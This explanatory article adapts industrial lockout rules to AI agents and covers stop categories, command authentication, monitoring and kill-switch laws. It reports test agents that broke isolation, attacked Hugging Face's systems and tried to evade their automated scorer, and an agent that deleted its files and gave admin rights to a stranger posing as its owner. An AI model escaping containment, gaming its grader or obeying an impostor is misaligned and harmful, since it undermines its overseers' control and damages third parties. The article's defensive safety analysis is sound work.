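# Lock-out and release procedures for human intervention in a running AI system

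## What it means to lock out a running AI system

Lockout is the practice of stopping a machine, disconnecting it from its energy sources, and securing it so that nobody can restart it until the person responsible agrees. Factories use it to protect people who clean, repair and unjam equipment. Operators of AI systems now need something similar, because many of these systems place orders, change files and direct robots. When such a system goes wrong, people have to stop or restrict it, keep it that way while they look for the fault, and return it to service only when that is safe. Most of the tested practice comes from older fields, especially industrial maintenance, and some of it fits software badly.

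### A stop that did not hold

In an invented example, an AI planner assigns jobs to 40 mobile robots in a warehouse and can also order stock from suppliers. Two technicians work on site in each shift, and a remote operations centre covers this warehouse and four other sites. One afternoon the planner starts sending robots into an aisle where robot 17 is stuck with plastic wrap around a wheel. A technician presses "pause" on the planner's screen, sees the robots stop, and goes into the aisle to cut the wrap away. In the remote centre, an operator notices that orders are piling up and the planner is idle, but her screen doesn't show why. She presses "resume", the planner reissues its unfinished jobs, and robot 17 drives off while the technician's hand is at its wheel.

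The technician had made a stop, an act that ends or suspends what a system is doing but does not by itself prevent a restart. His stop was also a pause, because it kept the planner's working state so that the planner could continue from the same point. That is why the old job for robot 17 was still pending. He needed a lock, which is a stop or restriction that stays in force until a person entitled to clear it does so. The lock would have been in his name, making him the lock holder, and the operator would have known whom to call.

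A release is the decision to clear a lock, based on a judgement that the fault is gone and that people are out of the way. Restarting the system is a separate, later step. The operator restarted the planner without a release. There was no lock to release, and she had no way of knowing that the technician thought he had one.

### The industrial rule and the accidents behind it

This accident has happened many times in factories. *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) general rule on lockout, describes several cases. One man was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles, when a colleague dusting the control room knocked a toggle switch. The mixer door closed on the man's head and killed him. A trainee had reached into a flour mixer to clean it when another worker pressed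 the wrong switch. A third employee was clearing scrap from beneath a large shear when a coworker hit the button that drove the blade. In each case, the machine still had power and a coworker started it. The flour company had an unwritten lockout procedure, but nobody followed it.

Before 1989 the United States had lockout provisions only for certain equipment, such as cranes, mechanical presses and sawmills. In other cases OSHA had to rely on an employer's general duty to keep a safe workplace, and if the employer contested the citation, the agency had to prove that the hazard was recognised and serious. In 1979 the United Auto Workers union petitioned for an emergency standard and attached case summaries for 22 members who had died in lockout-related accidents since 1974. OSHA declined to issue an emergency standard but began work on an ordinary one. It based the final rule, 29 CFR 1910.147,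 mainly on a 1982 consensus standard from the American National Standards Institute and published it on 1 September 1989. The agency expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries that led to lost workdays and 31,900 that did not.

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly, or release stored energy, and hurt an employee. Before such work begins, the employer must make sure someone has isolated the machine from its energy source and made it inoperative. The rule excludes normal production unless a worker has to bypass a guard or put part of the body into the danger zone. Unjamming counts as servicing, so in an American warehouse the rule would most likely cover the technician at robot 17.

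OSHA distinguishes two devices for keeping a machine off. A lockout device, typically a padlock, physically holds a breaker or valve in the safe position. A tagout device is a warning label fastened in the same place. Both must identify the employee who applied them. The lock must be strong enough that removing it takes bolt cutters or similar force, while the tag only has to be secure enough not to come off by accident. OSHA wants workers to learn that tags do not physically restrain anything and may create a "false sense of security". Employers must therefore use locks on any equipment that can take one, unless they can show that their tags protect people equally well. Equipment installed or substantially rebuilt since January 1990 must accept a lock.

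Most software offers the equivalent of a tag. A banner on the planner's screen reading "technician in aisle, do not resume" would have helped the remote operator a good deal, but she could still have clicked past it. A "resume" button that the software disables for everyone except the lock holder is closer to a padlock.

The rule also distinguishes authorized employees from affected employees. Authorized employees lock or tag a machine to service it. Only those doing the work may apply the locks, and each generally removes their own. Affected employees have jobs that involve operating the machine or working in the area where it is serviced. OSHA's *LOTO Tutorial*, the agency's plain-English guide, adds "other employees," who may just be nearby. Their employer must tell them about the procedure and the ban on restarting locked equipment.

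How far "the area" extends is open to interpretation. *Preventing OSHA Citations for Control of Hazardous Energy, Part 2*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, takes it to mean the space in which the equipment could endanger someone. By that test the remote operator, many kilometres away, is not in the area. But she operates the robots, and on a plain reading of the definition that alone makes her an affected employee. Affected employees must receive notice before a lock goes on and again after it comes off. The 1989 rule was written for presses and mixers, almost certainly without remote operations centres in mind, but under its notice requirement she would still have received the missing information.

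### Why a pause command is not isolation

Isolating a system means cutting it off from what lets it act, as opposed to commanding it to stop. For machines, OSHA accepts only mechanical devices that physically prevent the transmission or release of energy, such as a hand-operated circuit breaker, a disconnect switch, a valve in a pipe or a block under a raised part. Its definition excludes push buttons, selector switches and other devices in the control circuit, which carries commands rather than the energy that does the work. OSHA (2019) later stated in a request for information that an employer who relies on control-circuit devices during servicing does not comply with the rule.

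The definition does not include a reason for the exclusion. 3E's *LOTO 4.0*, a vendor's article, traces it to a 1980s premise that control systems could fail, become energized unexpectedly or otherwise prove less reliable than physical isolation. That is plausible, but the accidents in the 1989 notice point to a second reason, which applies even when nothing fails. The shear's control button worked as its makers intended. A working control circuit responds to any start command, so as long as power reaches the motor, anyone who can send that command can restart the machine. Once a worker has opened and padlocked the breaker, the command can't start it.

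The planner's "pause" is a control-circuit device that stops the planner from issuing new jobs. A network, the fleet management software and the robot's own controller all sit between the planner and the wheels of robot 17, and the battery stays connected the whole time. A delayed message, a software fault or a second operator could set the robot moving. Where a machine can injure people, a software pause is a reasonable way to stop traffic, but nobody should rely on it when reaching into the machine.

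The technician can isolate robot 17 fairly simply, by removing its battery. OSHA exempts cord-and-plug equipment from the rule if unplugging it removes the danger and the person doing the work has exclusive control of the plug. EC&M's *Preventing OSHA Citations for Control of Hazardous Energy, Part 1* applies the same reasoning to batteries, giving the example of removing one from a reciprocating saw before changing the blade. This is a trade magazine's interpretation, not an OSHA ruling. Unlike a saw, a warehouse robot may also be holding up a loaded shelf, which can still come down after the battery is out. Removing robot 17's battery doesn't stop the other 39 robots from driving into the aisle, so the technician needs to isolate the robot he is working on and also lock out whatever sends the others towards him.

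According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), OSHA plans to publish a proposal by November 2026 to modernise the rule, probably to cover computer-based controls. The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, cites recent advances that "may have" made control-circuit devices safer and lists costs, benefits and risks as still under development. The exclusion stands until OSHA finishes a new rule. Even a more permissive rule would not obviously help the warehouse, because the entry concerns controls that equipment manufacturers design for hazardous energy, while a planner's pause function is a convenience for managing work.

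### The parts of an agent

The planner is an AI agent. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), describes AI agents as systems that combine language models with sensors, tools, actuators, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users, and that take actions a chatbot would only describe. Anyone who wants to lock out an agent has to know what each of these parts does.

Suppose the planner orders 500 cardboard boxes. The model, a trained neural network, only produces text. It receives a description of the stock levels and writes a request for boxes. A second program, often called the scaffold or harness, recognises the request and executes it by calling a tool, here the supplier's ordering interface. The supplier's server accepts the call because it carries a credential, a digital key that identifies the warehouse as a customer. The program then passes the supplier's reply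 back to the model, which produces the next piece of text, and the loop repeats. A scheduled job on a server starts the loop again every ten minutes, whether or not anyone is watching.

A stop at any one of these points leaves something over.

| What staff cut off | What ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model | New decisions | Jobs already on the robots; a program that retries or switches to a backup model |
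| The program that executes outputs | The current loop | The scheduled job, which starts a new copy |
| One tool, such as ordering | Orders by that route | Robot traffic; orders by another route that accepts the same credential |
| The credentials | New calls that need them | Sessions already open; orders the supplier has accepted |
| The scheduled jobs | Fresh starts | The copy that is running now |

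The technician's pause acted on the second row at most. Cutting off credentials is the closest equivalent to opening a breaker, because it takes effect outside the agent and works even if the agent's program misbehaves. It is still weaker than a breaker, because it works only if a supplier's server checks the credential each time it is used.

### What carries over from machines

Much of the thinking behind industrial lockouts also applies to software. A lock needs a name on it, the people who might restart the system need to know about it, and cutting off the system's means of action is better than asking it to stay still. Maintenance workers also learned that one machine can have several sources of danger. In another of the cases that OSHA listed in 1989, an employee was removing paper from a waste hogger, a machine that shreds scrap. Somebody had shut down the hogger but not the conveyor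 that fed it, and the employee fell onto the conveyor, which carried him into the hogger's opening. In a further case, two men were repairing a press brake whose power had been off for ten minutes, but its flywheel was still turning. The flywheel tore a metal bar out of their hands, and the bar killed a colleague watching from a ladder.

A scheduled job that starts a new copy of an agent is like a conveyor that nobody shut down. An in-flight action, which the agent issued before the stop and which is not yet complete, is like a flywheel that is still turning. A technician can walk round a press and count what feeds it, but copies of an agent may run on several servers, some of them in another company's data centre, and nobody can tell from the warehouse floor how many there are. A flywheel also comes to rest if people wait long enough, but an order for 500 boxes still goes ahead. The supplier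 packs it and a lorry delivers it on Thursday, even if the planner has been off since Monday. After stopping an agent, somebody therefore has to find and cancel such orders, a task that doesn't arise when switching off a mixer.

Perez illustrates the point about location with a case from July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test of cyber capabilities, run with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could see the harm but could stop it only within its own systems, and OpenAI, which ran the agents, did not yet know they were the source.

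Perez also concludes from the case that an agent can act strategically to avoid being stopped. A train resists braking only through its momentum, but a capable agent can work out how the mechanism meant to halt it operates and find a way around it. The July incident partly supports this conclusion. The agents got past the barriers of their test environment and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them, but in his account none of them defied an order to halt. Their behaviour is still reason enough not to rely on a lock that works only if the agent's own program honours it, since such a lock gives little protection against a system that has already left the limits its operators set.

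### Interruptibility

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully covered how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

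AI researchers and developers call this requirement interruptibility. The people in charge of an agent must be able to pause, redirect or halt it, or undo what it has done, at any moment and without causing new harm, and the agent must have no way of interfering with the controls they use. In practice, the developer has to build those controls outside the agent's own reasoning, and the organisation that deploys the agent decides what should trigger them. Halting the agent does not reverse its effects, so whoever controls the environment in which it acts has to do that where necessary, which for the warehouse would include cancelling the boxes.

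The principle is broader than industrial lockout because it includes undoing, but narrower because it covers tampering by the AI system and not a restart by another person. In the example, the planner paused when the technician paused it and did not tamper with anything. A person in another building then started it again, which is what the padlock in industrial lockout is meant to prevent.

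## Deciding who may impose a lock

The warehouse's managers first have to decide who may lock the planner. The technician beside robot 17 is the obvious candidate, but a lorry driver at the loading bay might see the trouble first, the remote operator has a better view of the orders, and a monitoring program could detect a run of strange orders before any of them. The company that supplies the planner's model, or a government agency, might also want to stop it for reasons nobody in the warehouse knows. Older industries have tried all of these options, choosing mostly by how easily people can see the danger and how much harm a sudden stop can do.

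### Bystanders, operators, sensors and regulators

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. Perez treats this as the simplest case, because a rider can see the danger without training and pressing the button usually makes everyone safer. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, accordingly calls for a stop function that a single human action triggers and that overrides all other functions.

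A refinery holds hot material under pressure, and someone who cuts the power or shuts a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release they wanted to prevent. US federal law therefore assigns emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1980. California narrowed this gap after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its refinery rule, in force since October 2017, requires employers to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

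The California arrangement still depends on the operator judging the situation correctly. In 2014, control-room alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, indicated high pressure. Staff attributed it to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, and a release of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers.

Process plants also have automatic triggers for this reason. A separate system of sensors, logic and valves brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold, and in a common design a loss of power has the same effect. Engineers can set the threshold because they know in advance which pressure is too high. Such a threshold is harder to write for an AI agent, which may go wrong through a series of steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a 2026 experiment by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of an agent's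 violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That is encouraging, but people will only tolerate such a trigger if it doesn't constantly fire for no reason.

Outside authorities act more slowly but can see more. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. China had done so two days earlier. No single crew or airline could have made that decision for the whole fleet. Other regulators have weaker powers. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. Instead, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Courts and agencies mostly act after the harm, and Perez considers them worst equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. A regulator can't help a technician in an aisle, but it may be the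 only body that can act on a flaw in a model used by thousands of companies.

Railways mix these answers. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all had to carry detonators, small charges that went off under a train's wheels and obliged its driver to stop. Passengers on current British trains have more limited power. Their alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. The alarm's effect therefore depends on what a sudden halt would do. The warehouse could copy this by letting anyone on the floor stop the robot in front of them but only request a stop to the planner, which affects every robot and order.

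### Easy to stop, hard to release

Many safety rules make it easy to stop a machine and hard to start it again, because the two decisions require different knowledge. To stop the machine, a person only has to see that something looks wrong, and the nearest person often can. Whoever releases the lock has to know what went wrong, whether the repair worked and whether people are clear, which takes time to find out.

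The mistakes also differ in severity. A needless stop usually wastes some time, but a premature release can let a robot run over someone's hand. The 1898 railway rules took account of this. A driver who ran over a detonator and then received no signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal, so a breakdown in communication favoured stopping.

In software, by contrast, the stop button often sits behind a login. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The lorry driver has no account on the planner either. A physical button on each robot would solve that problem and would still work if the network were down.

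### What easy stopping costs

A stop can itself hurt people. An escalator normally halts gradually, but its emergency button stops it at once and can throw riders forward. People also misuse emergency controls on purpose. Perez cites the train operator Greater Anglia, which counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or almost 19 minutes each. Britain has long fined people for this, but fines deter only people who can be identified, and when everyone on a platform can reach the button, it may be impossible to tell who pressed it.

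Washington's transit authority tried to prevent pranks by not publicising the stop buttons on its escalators. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Preventing pranks this way was not worth it, because it slowed rescue in the emergencies the buttons were meant for.

Bystanders may not press a stop button even when it is marked. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, and none used the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to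 use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, as may the publicity about McCluskey's death, but one later incident isn't enough to separate their effects.

Even trained people sometimes fail to use a stop. An aircraft's approach is unstable if, for example, its speed or path is outside set limits close to the runway. The pilots are then supposed to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites, only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, even though pilots have full authority to act and a written rule requiring it. Most of the landings they continue presumably end well, which would make the rule feel less urgent each time. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find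 hard to ignore.

People who do use a stop also need to know that it has worked. In 2013 smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. Although the alarm functioned correctly, they saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. If the warehouse gives floor workers a button to request that the planner be stopped, it should also give them a light that shows when someone has received the request.

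### Checking who sent the command

A machine's stop button can be left available to anyone because the person pressing it has to be there and can stop only that machine. A command sent over a network could come from anyone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes a stranger who changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and then gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. It had inferred who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation, without checking further.

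Most of the damage came from the instructions that accompanied the shutdown. A forged pause delays work by about an hour, but deleted files may be gone for good, and a stranger with administrative privileges can do whatever the owner could. A stop command should therefore not authorize anyone to delete data, change permissions or restart anything.

The model should not check who sent a command, because a display name is text that anyone can type, and the model receives it along with all its other text. A conventional program outside the model can authenticate the command, which means verifying that it comes from the person it appears to come from. The program checks that the sender holds the right credential, which a stranger who had only copied a display name would lack, and that the message is new, not a recording of an old one. It then checks that the sender's role permits this particular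 stop, records the sender's name and acts.

Attackers may also want to disable the stop mechanism. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Authentication takes time, however, and a technician who has forgotten a password shouldn't have to stand and watch the robots drive on. It makes sense to ask for less proof when a stop is local and easy to reverse. One workable division for the warehouse would be this:

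| Who or what | May stop at once | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the floor | The robot in front of them | None; the button is on the robot |
| Technician on shift | All robots on the site | A badge or key at a wall panel |
| Remote operator | The planner, including its orders | A personal login and an authenticated command |
| Monitoring program | Ordering, above a set limit | Its own credential, valid only for stopping |

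Even a request from an unverified sender could trigger a short pause and a call to the remote operator, who would investigate. An outsider could abuse this to halt the warehouse repeatedly, so staff would need a way to block the source.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

People who receive an alarm may decide not to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity by agents under evaluation, about two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. One of its internal teams had seen warning signs as early as late May.

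After the incident, OpenAI first paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

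The company also changed how its staff must respond to an alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a monitoring system that starts with detectors that need little compute and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

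In June the staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. That is a much better default for people who are tired, unsure or reluctant to interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment, but it may not be enough on its own. Pilots are also required to break off unstable approaches, and some continue anyway. OpenAI's responders can still persuade themselves that an alert is false. The company also says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it doesn't name the roles.

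The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Few warehouse operators would pay that much to monitor a planner, but they could apply the same default to a much simpler alarm.

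Thirty minutes is also a long time for a fast system. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the system. A pause that late might be soon enough for the warehouse's orders, since staff could still cancel most of them. It would be too late for a robot heading towards a technician, or for the trading agent in another of Perez's scenarios, which sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. For severe cases, OpenAI eventually aims to have a shutdown procedure that needs no human decision.

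### When pausing first pays

Whether to pause before checking an alarm depends on what the pause costs, what a real fault costs and how likely the alarm is to be true. Suppose pausing the planner costs the warehouse 1,000 dollars an hour in late deliveries, and staff need an hour to check an alarm. A real fault left running for that hour costs 30,000 dollars, and a pause would prevent the whole loss.

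If staff pause first, they lose 1,000 dollars whether or not the alarm is true. If they leave the planner running while they check, they lose nothing when the alarm is false and 30,000 when it is true. With *p* as the probability that the alarm is true, the average cost of leaving it running is *p* × 30,000. Pausing first is therefore cheaper when

*p* × 30,000 > 1,000, or *p* > 1/30, which is about 3.3%.

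Each pause costs the warehouse 1,000 dollars, and pausing for a real alarm prevents a loss of 30,000. Pausing for every alarm therefore breaks even when one alarm in 30 is real, even though the other 29 pauses are needless. If one alarm in 20 is real, the warehouse spends 20,000 dollars to prevent that loss, but if only one in 50 is real, it spends 50,000.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If half the loss comes from orders that the supplier has already accepted, a pause saves only 15,000 dollars and the threshold doubles to 6.7%. If checking takes four hours and the possible loss stays at 30,000 dollars, the threshold rises to 13.3%. A faster check lowers the threshold, so spending money to speed up diagnosis also makes precautionary pauses cheaper.

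In practice, *p* is the hardest number to estimate. If two of a warehouse's 40 alarms were real, the estimate would be 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%, a range that includes the threshold. The calculation also omits the effect of false alarms on staff, who may check the thirtieth alarm less carefully after 29 false ones in a row.

This calculation applies to financial losses. When a robot may injure someone, the possible harm so outweighs an hour's delay that any credible alarm justifies a stop. OpenAI's rule similarly requires a pause unless responders can rule out the danger, which is sensible if the company believes a real breach would do far more harm than interrupting the research.

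### Laws outside the United States

Legislators have mostly required that someone be able to stop an AI system without specifying who. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build a stop button into high-risk systems. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend use if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Perez points out that neither article specifies who within these organisations may order a halt, or on what evidence.

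Neither duty applies yet. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. According to *The National Law Review*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The warehouse's planner may fall outside these rules, since it isn't obvious that assigning jobs to robots is a high-risk use.

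Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only at a government agency's request. An outside authority therefore has to initiate the shutdown, though it is unlikely to be the first to notice a fault. All the rules Perez surveyed, including Korea's and Vietnam's, are incomplete.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law specifically gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes two main provisions. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and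 the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

The bill would apply to few companies. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news agency, reports that it covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The secretary could act if such a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The secretary could also act if a system's unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so the department might first have a company limit access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers.

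A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it, in keeping with the principle that stopping should be easy and release hard. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

It is less clear that the power could be used quickly enough. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and by then an emergency order might prevent little unless officials had learned of the problem some other way. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face incident, which prompted the bill, began in an internal test, so the bill might not have covered it.

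Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, is more cautious in his support. He says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a kill switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself but would set an emergency baseline that developers have to meet.

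Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects to that baseline in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He expects companies to do only the minimum the government requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. He thinks it very unlikely that officials could use the power in time, and fears that they would misuse it against an information technology, with consequences for free speech. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed, partly because of similar fears. The 15-day reporting period gives some support to his point about speed. His worry about abuse is harder to judge, because the bill provides for proportionality and court review, but a company would have to comply before it could argue its case.

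Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific than the EU's law about who decides, because it names the official. But it gives an AI company's customers no say in the order. If an order covered the planner's model, the warehouse might lose its planner overnight, much as customers lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 when Anthropic withdrew it after a US export-control directive. Many firms also aren't ready to stop an agent themselves. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% reported having no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so the figure deserves some caution.

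On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair eight days earlier, wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for mandatory kill switches in both parties, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while different parties control Congress and the White House.

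## Choosing between a full stop, a pause and a restriction

Someone entitled to lock the planner still has to decide how much of it to stop. They could slow the robots down, take away the planner's ordering tool, pause the planner, or shut it down and halt all 40 robots. Taking away the ordering tool is a restriction, a lock that removes some of a system's abilities and leaves the rest running. It keeps goods moving but may miss part of the fault. A full stop is more likely to contain the whole fault, but it disrupts more work and can itself do damage. The sensible aim is the smallest lock that blocks every way the fault could do further harm, but people usually have to choose before they know what the fault is.

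### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, a reference page from the robot maker Universal Robots, summarises them. The right-hand column, which is not part of the standard, adds the closest analogy for a software agent.

| Category | On a machine | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
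| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Kill the program and revoke its credentials, even in mid-step |
| 1 | The controller brings the machine to rest, then the power goes off | Let the program finish or cancel its current step, then end it and revoke its credentials |
| 2 | The controller brings the machine to rest and the power stays on | Stop the program from taking new steps, but keep its working state, open sessions and credentials |

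A category 0 stop cuts the power, which doesn't necessarily halt a machine quickly. According to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a motor drive coasts to a stop, and outside forces can change how long this takes. A raised load, for instance, can keep turning the motor after the power is cut. Robot arms can brake, but according to Universal Robots' *Glossary* each joint then brakes as fast as possible, so the arm may leave its programmed path and could hit something beside it. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. One ABB robot controller allows about a second for this before it cuts the power, according to the manual reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

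A controlled stop is gentler than an abrupt one, but it depends on a working controller. Universal Robots uses the abrupt stop, category 0, when a robot exceeds a safety limit or when a safety-related part of its control system has a fault. Software involves the same trade-off. An agent's program can finish its current step neatly only if the program still works, whereas revoking its credentials is effective even if the program is faulty. An abrupt stop also makes restarting harder. Under NFPA 79, the equivalent American standard, a machine needs a reset to its initial state after a category 0 stop, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Similarly, a killed program restarts without its working memory unless it saved a copy.

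Category 2 requires the most trust, because the machine stays ready to move. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for stopping a machine in a dangerous situation and reserves it for changes of operating mode. The technician who pressed "pause" before reaching under robot 17 had made the software equivalent of a category 2 stop. Even a category 0 stop wouldn't necessarily have isolated the robot, since Schneider Electric's drives can perform one without interrupting the supply voltage. The categories describe only how a machine comes to rest, so the technician still has to take out the battery to keep the robot at rest while he works.

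### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat, and a pump circulates cooling water round the vessel. Cutting power to the whole plant stops the pump, but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. The temperature and pressure rise, and the vessel may burst or release toxic gas. In an ordered shutdown, operators shut off the supply of fresh chemicals, keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down, release the pressure, and only then stop the pump.

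Engineers design this sequence in advance. As Perez describes, they also add relief valves and physical containment for failures that the operators and the automatic shutdown system miss. American law also allows for the sequence. When a federal court halts work because of an imminent danger, its order can't exclude the people needed to bring operations to a "safe and orderly" end.

Software can be stopped halfway through an operation. Suppose a program transfers 200 dollars by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another. If someone kills the program between those steps, the 200 dollars are missing from both accounts. Databases prevent this by treating the two steps as one transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. After a crash, the database undoes any unfinished transaction. This is a rollback. According to TechTarget, a technology news site, a rollback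 after a mid-transaction stop might lose only some of that transaction's data.

However, a rollback can't undo changes in another company's database. When the planner orders 500 boxes, the supplier accepts the order a moment before the planner enters it in the warehouse's own records. If a technician kills the planner between those two steps, the boxes are on their way but the warehouse has no record of them. After the restart, the records still show low stock, so the planner orders another 500 boxes that the warehouse doesn't need.

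The warehouse can make abrupt stops less harmful by having the program record each order, with a unique number, before sending it. After a stop, staff can ask the supplier about every number that has no confirmation, and a supplier whose system recognises repeated numbers can reject duplicates. A controlled stop needs a deadline so that a faulty planner can't delay it indefinitely. The planner might get ten seconds to finish or cancel its current step, then lose its credentials whether or not it has done so. If the current step is itself harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster, staff should cut it off at once and sort out the records later.

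### Defining a safe state

Any of these stops should leave the system in a safe state. The EU's AI Act uses that term without defining it, so whoever runs a system has to write a definition. "The planner is off" isn't enough, because robots may still be moving and the supplier may still be packing boxes. A useful definition consists of conditions that someone on shift can check. The warehouse might use these:

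| Area | What must be true | How staff check |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Every robot stands still with its load supported; none blocks an exit or touches a person | A technician looks down each aisle from outside it |
| Data | The records show every job as finished, cancelled or unconfirmed | The remote operator compares the planner's job list with the robots' own |
| Money | The planner can't place orders or payments; staff have a list of orders that suppliers have accepted but not delivered | The operator confirms the block and calls the suppliers |
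| Dependent services | The loading bay has a manual list of urgent deliveries; robots that must keep their charge can do so | The technician calls the bay and checks the chargers |

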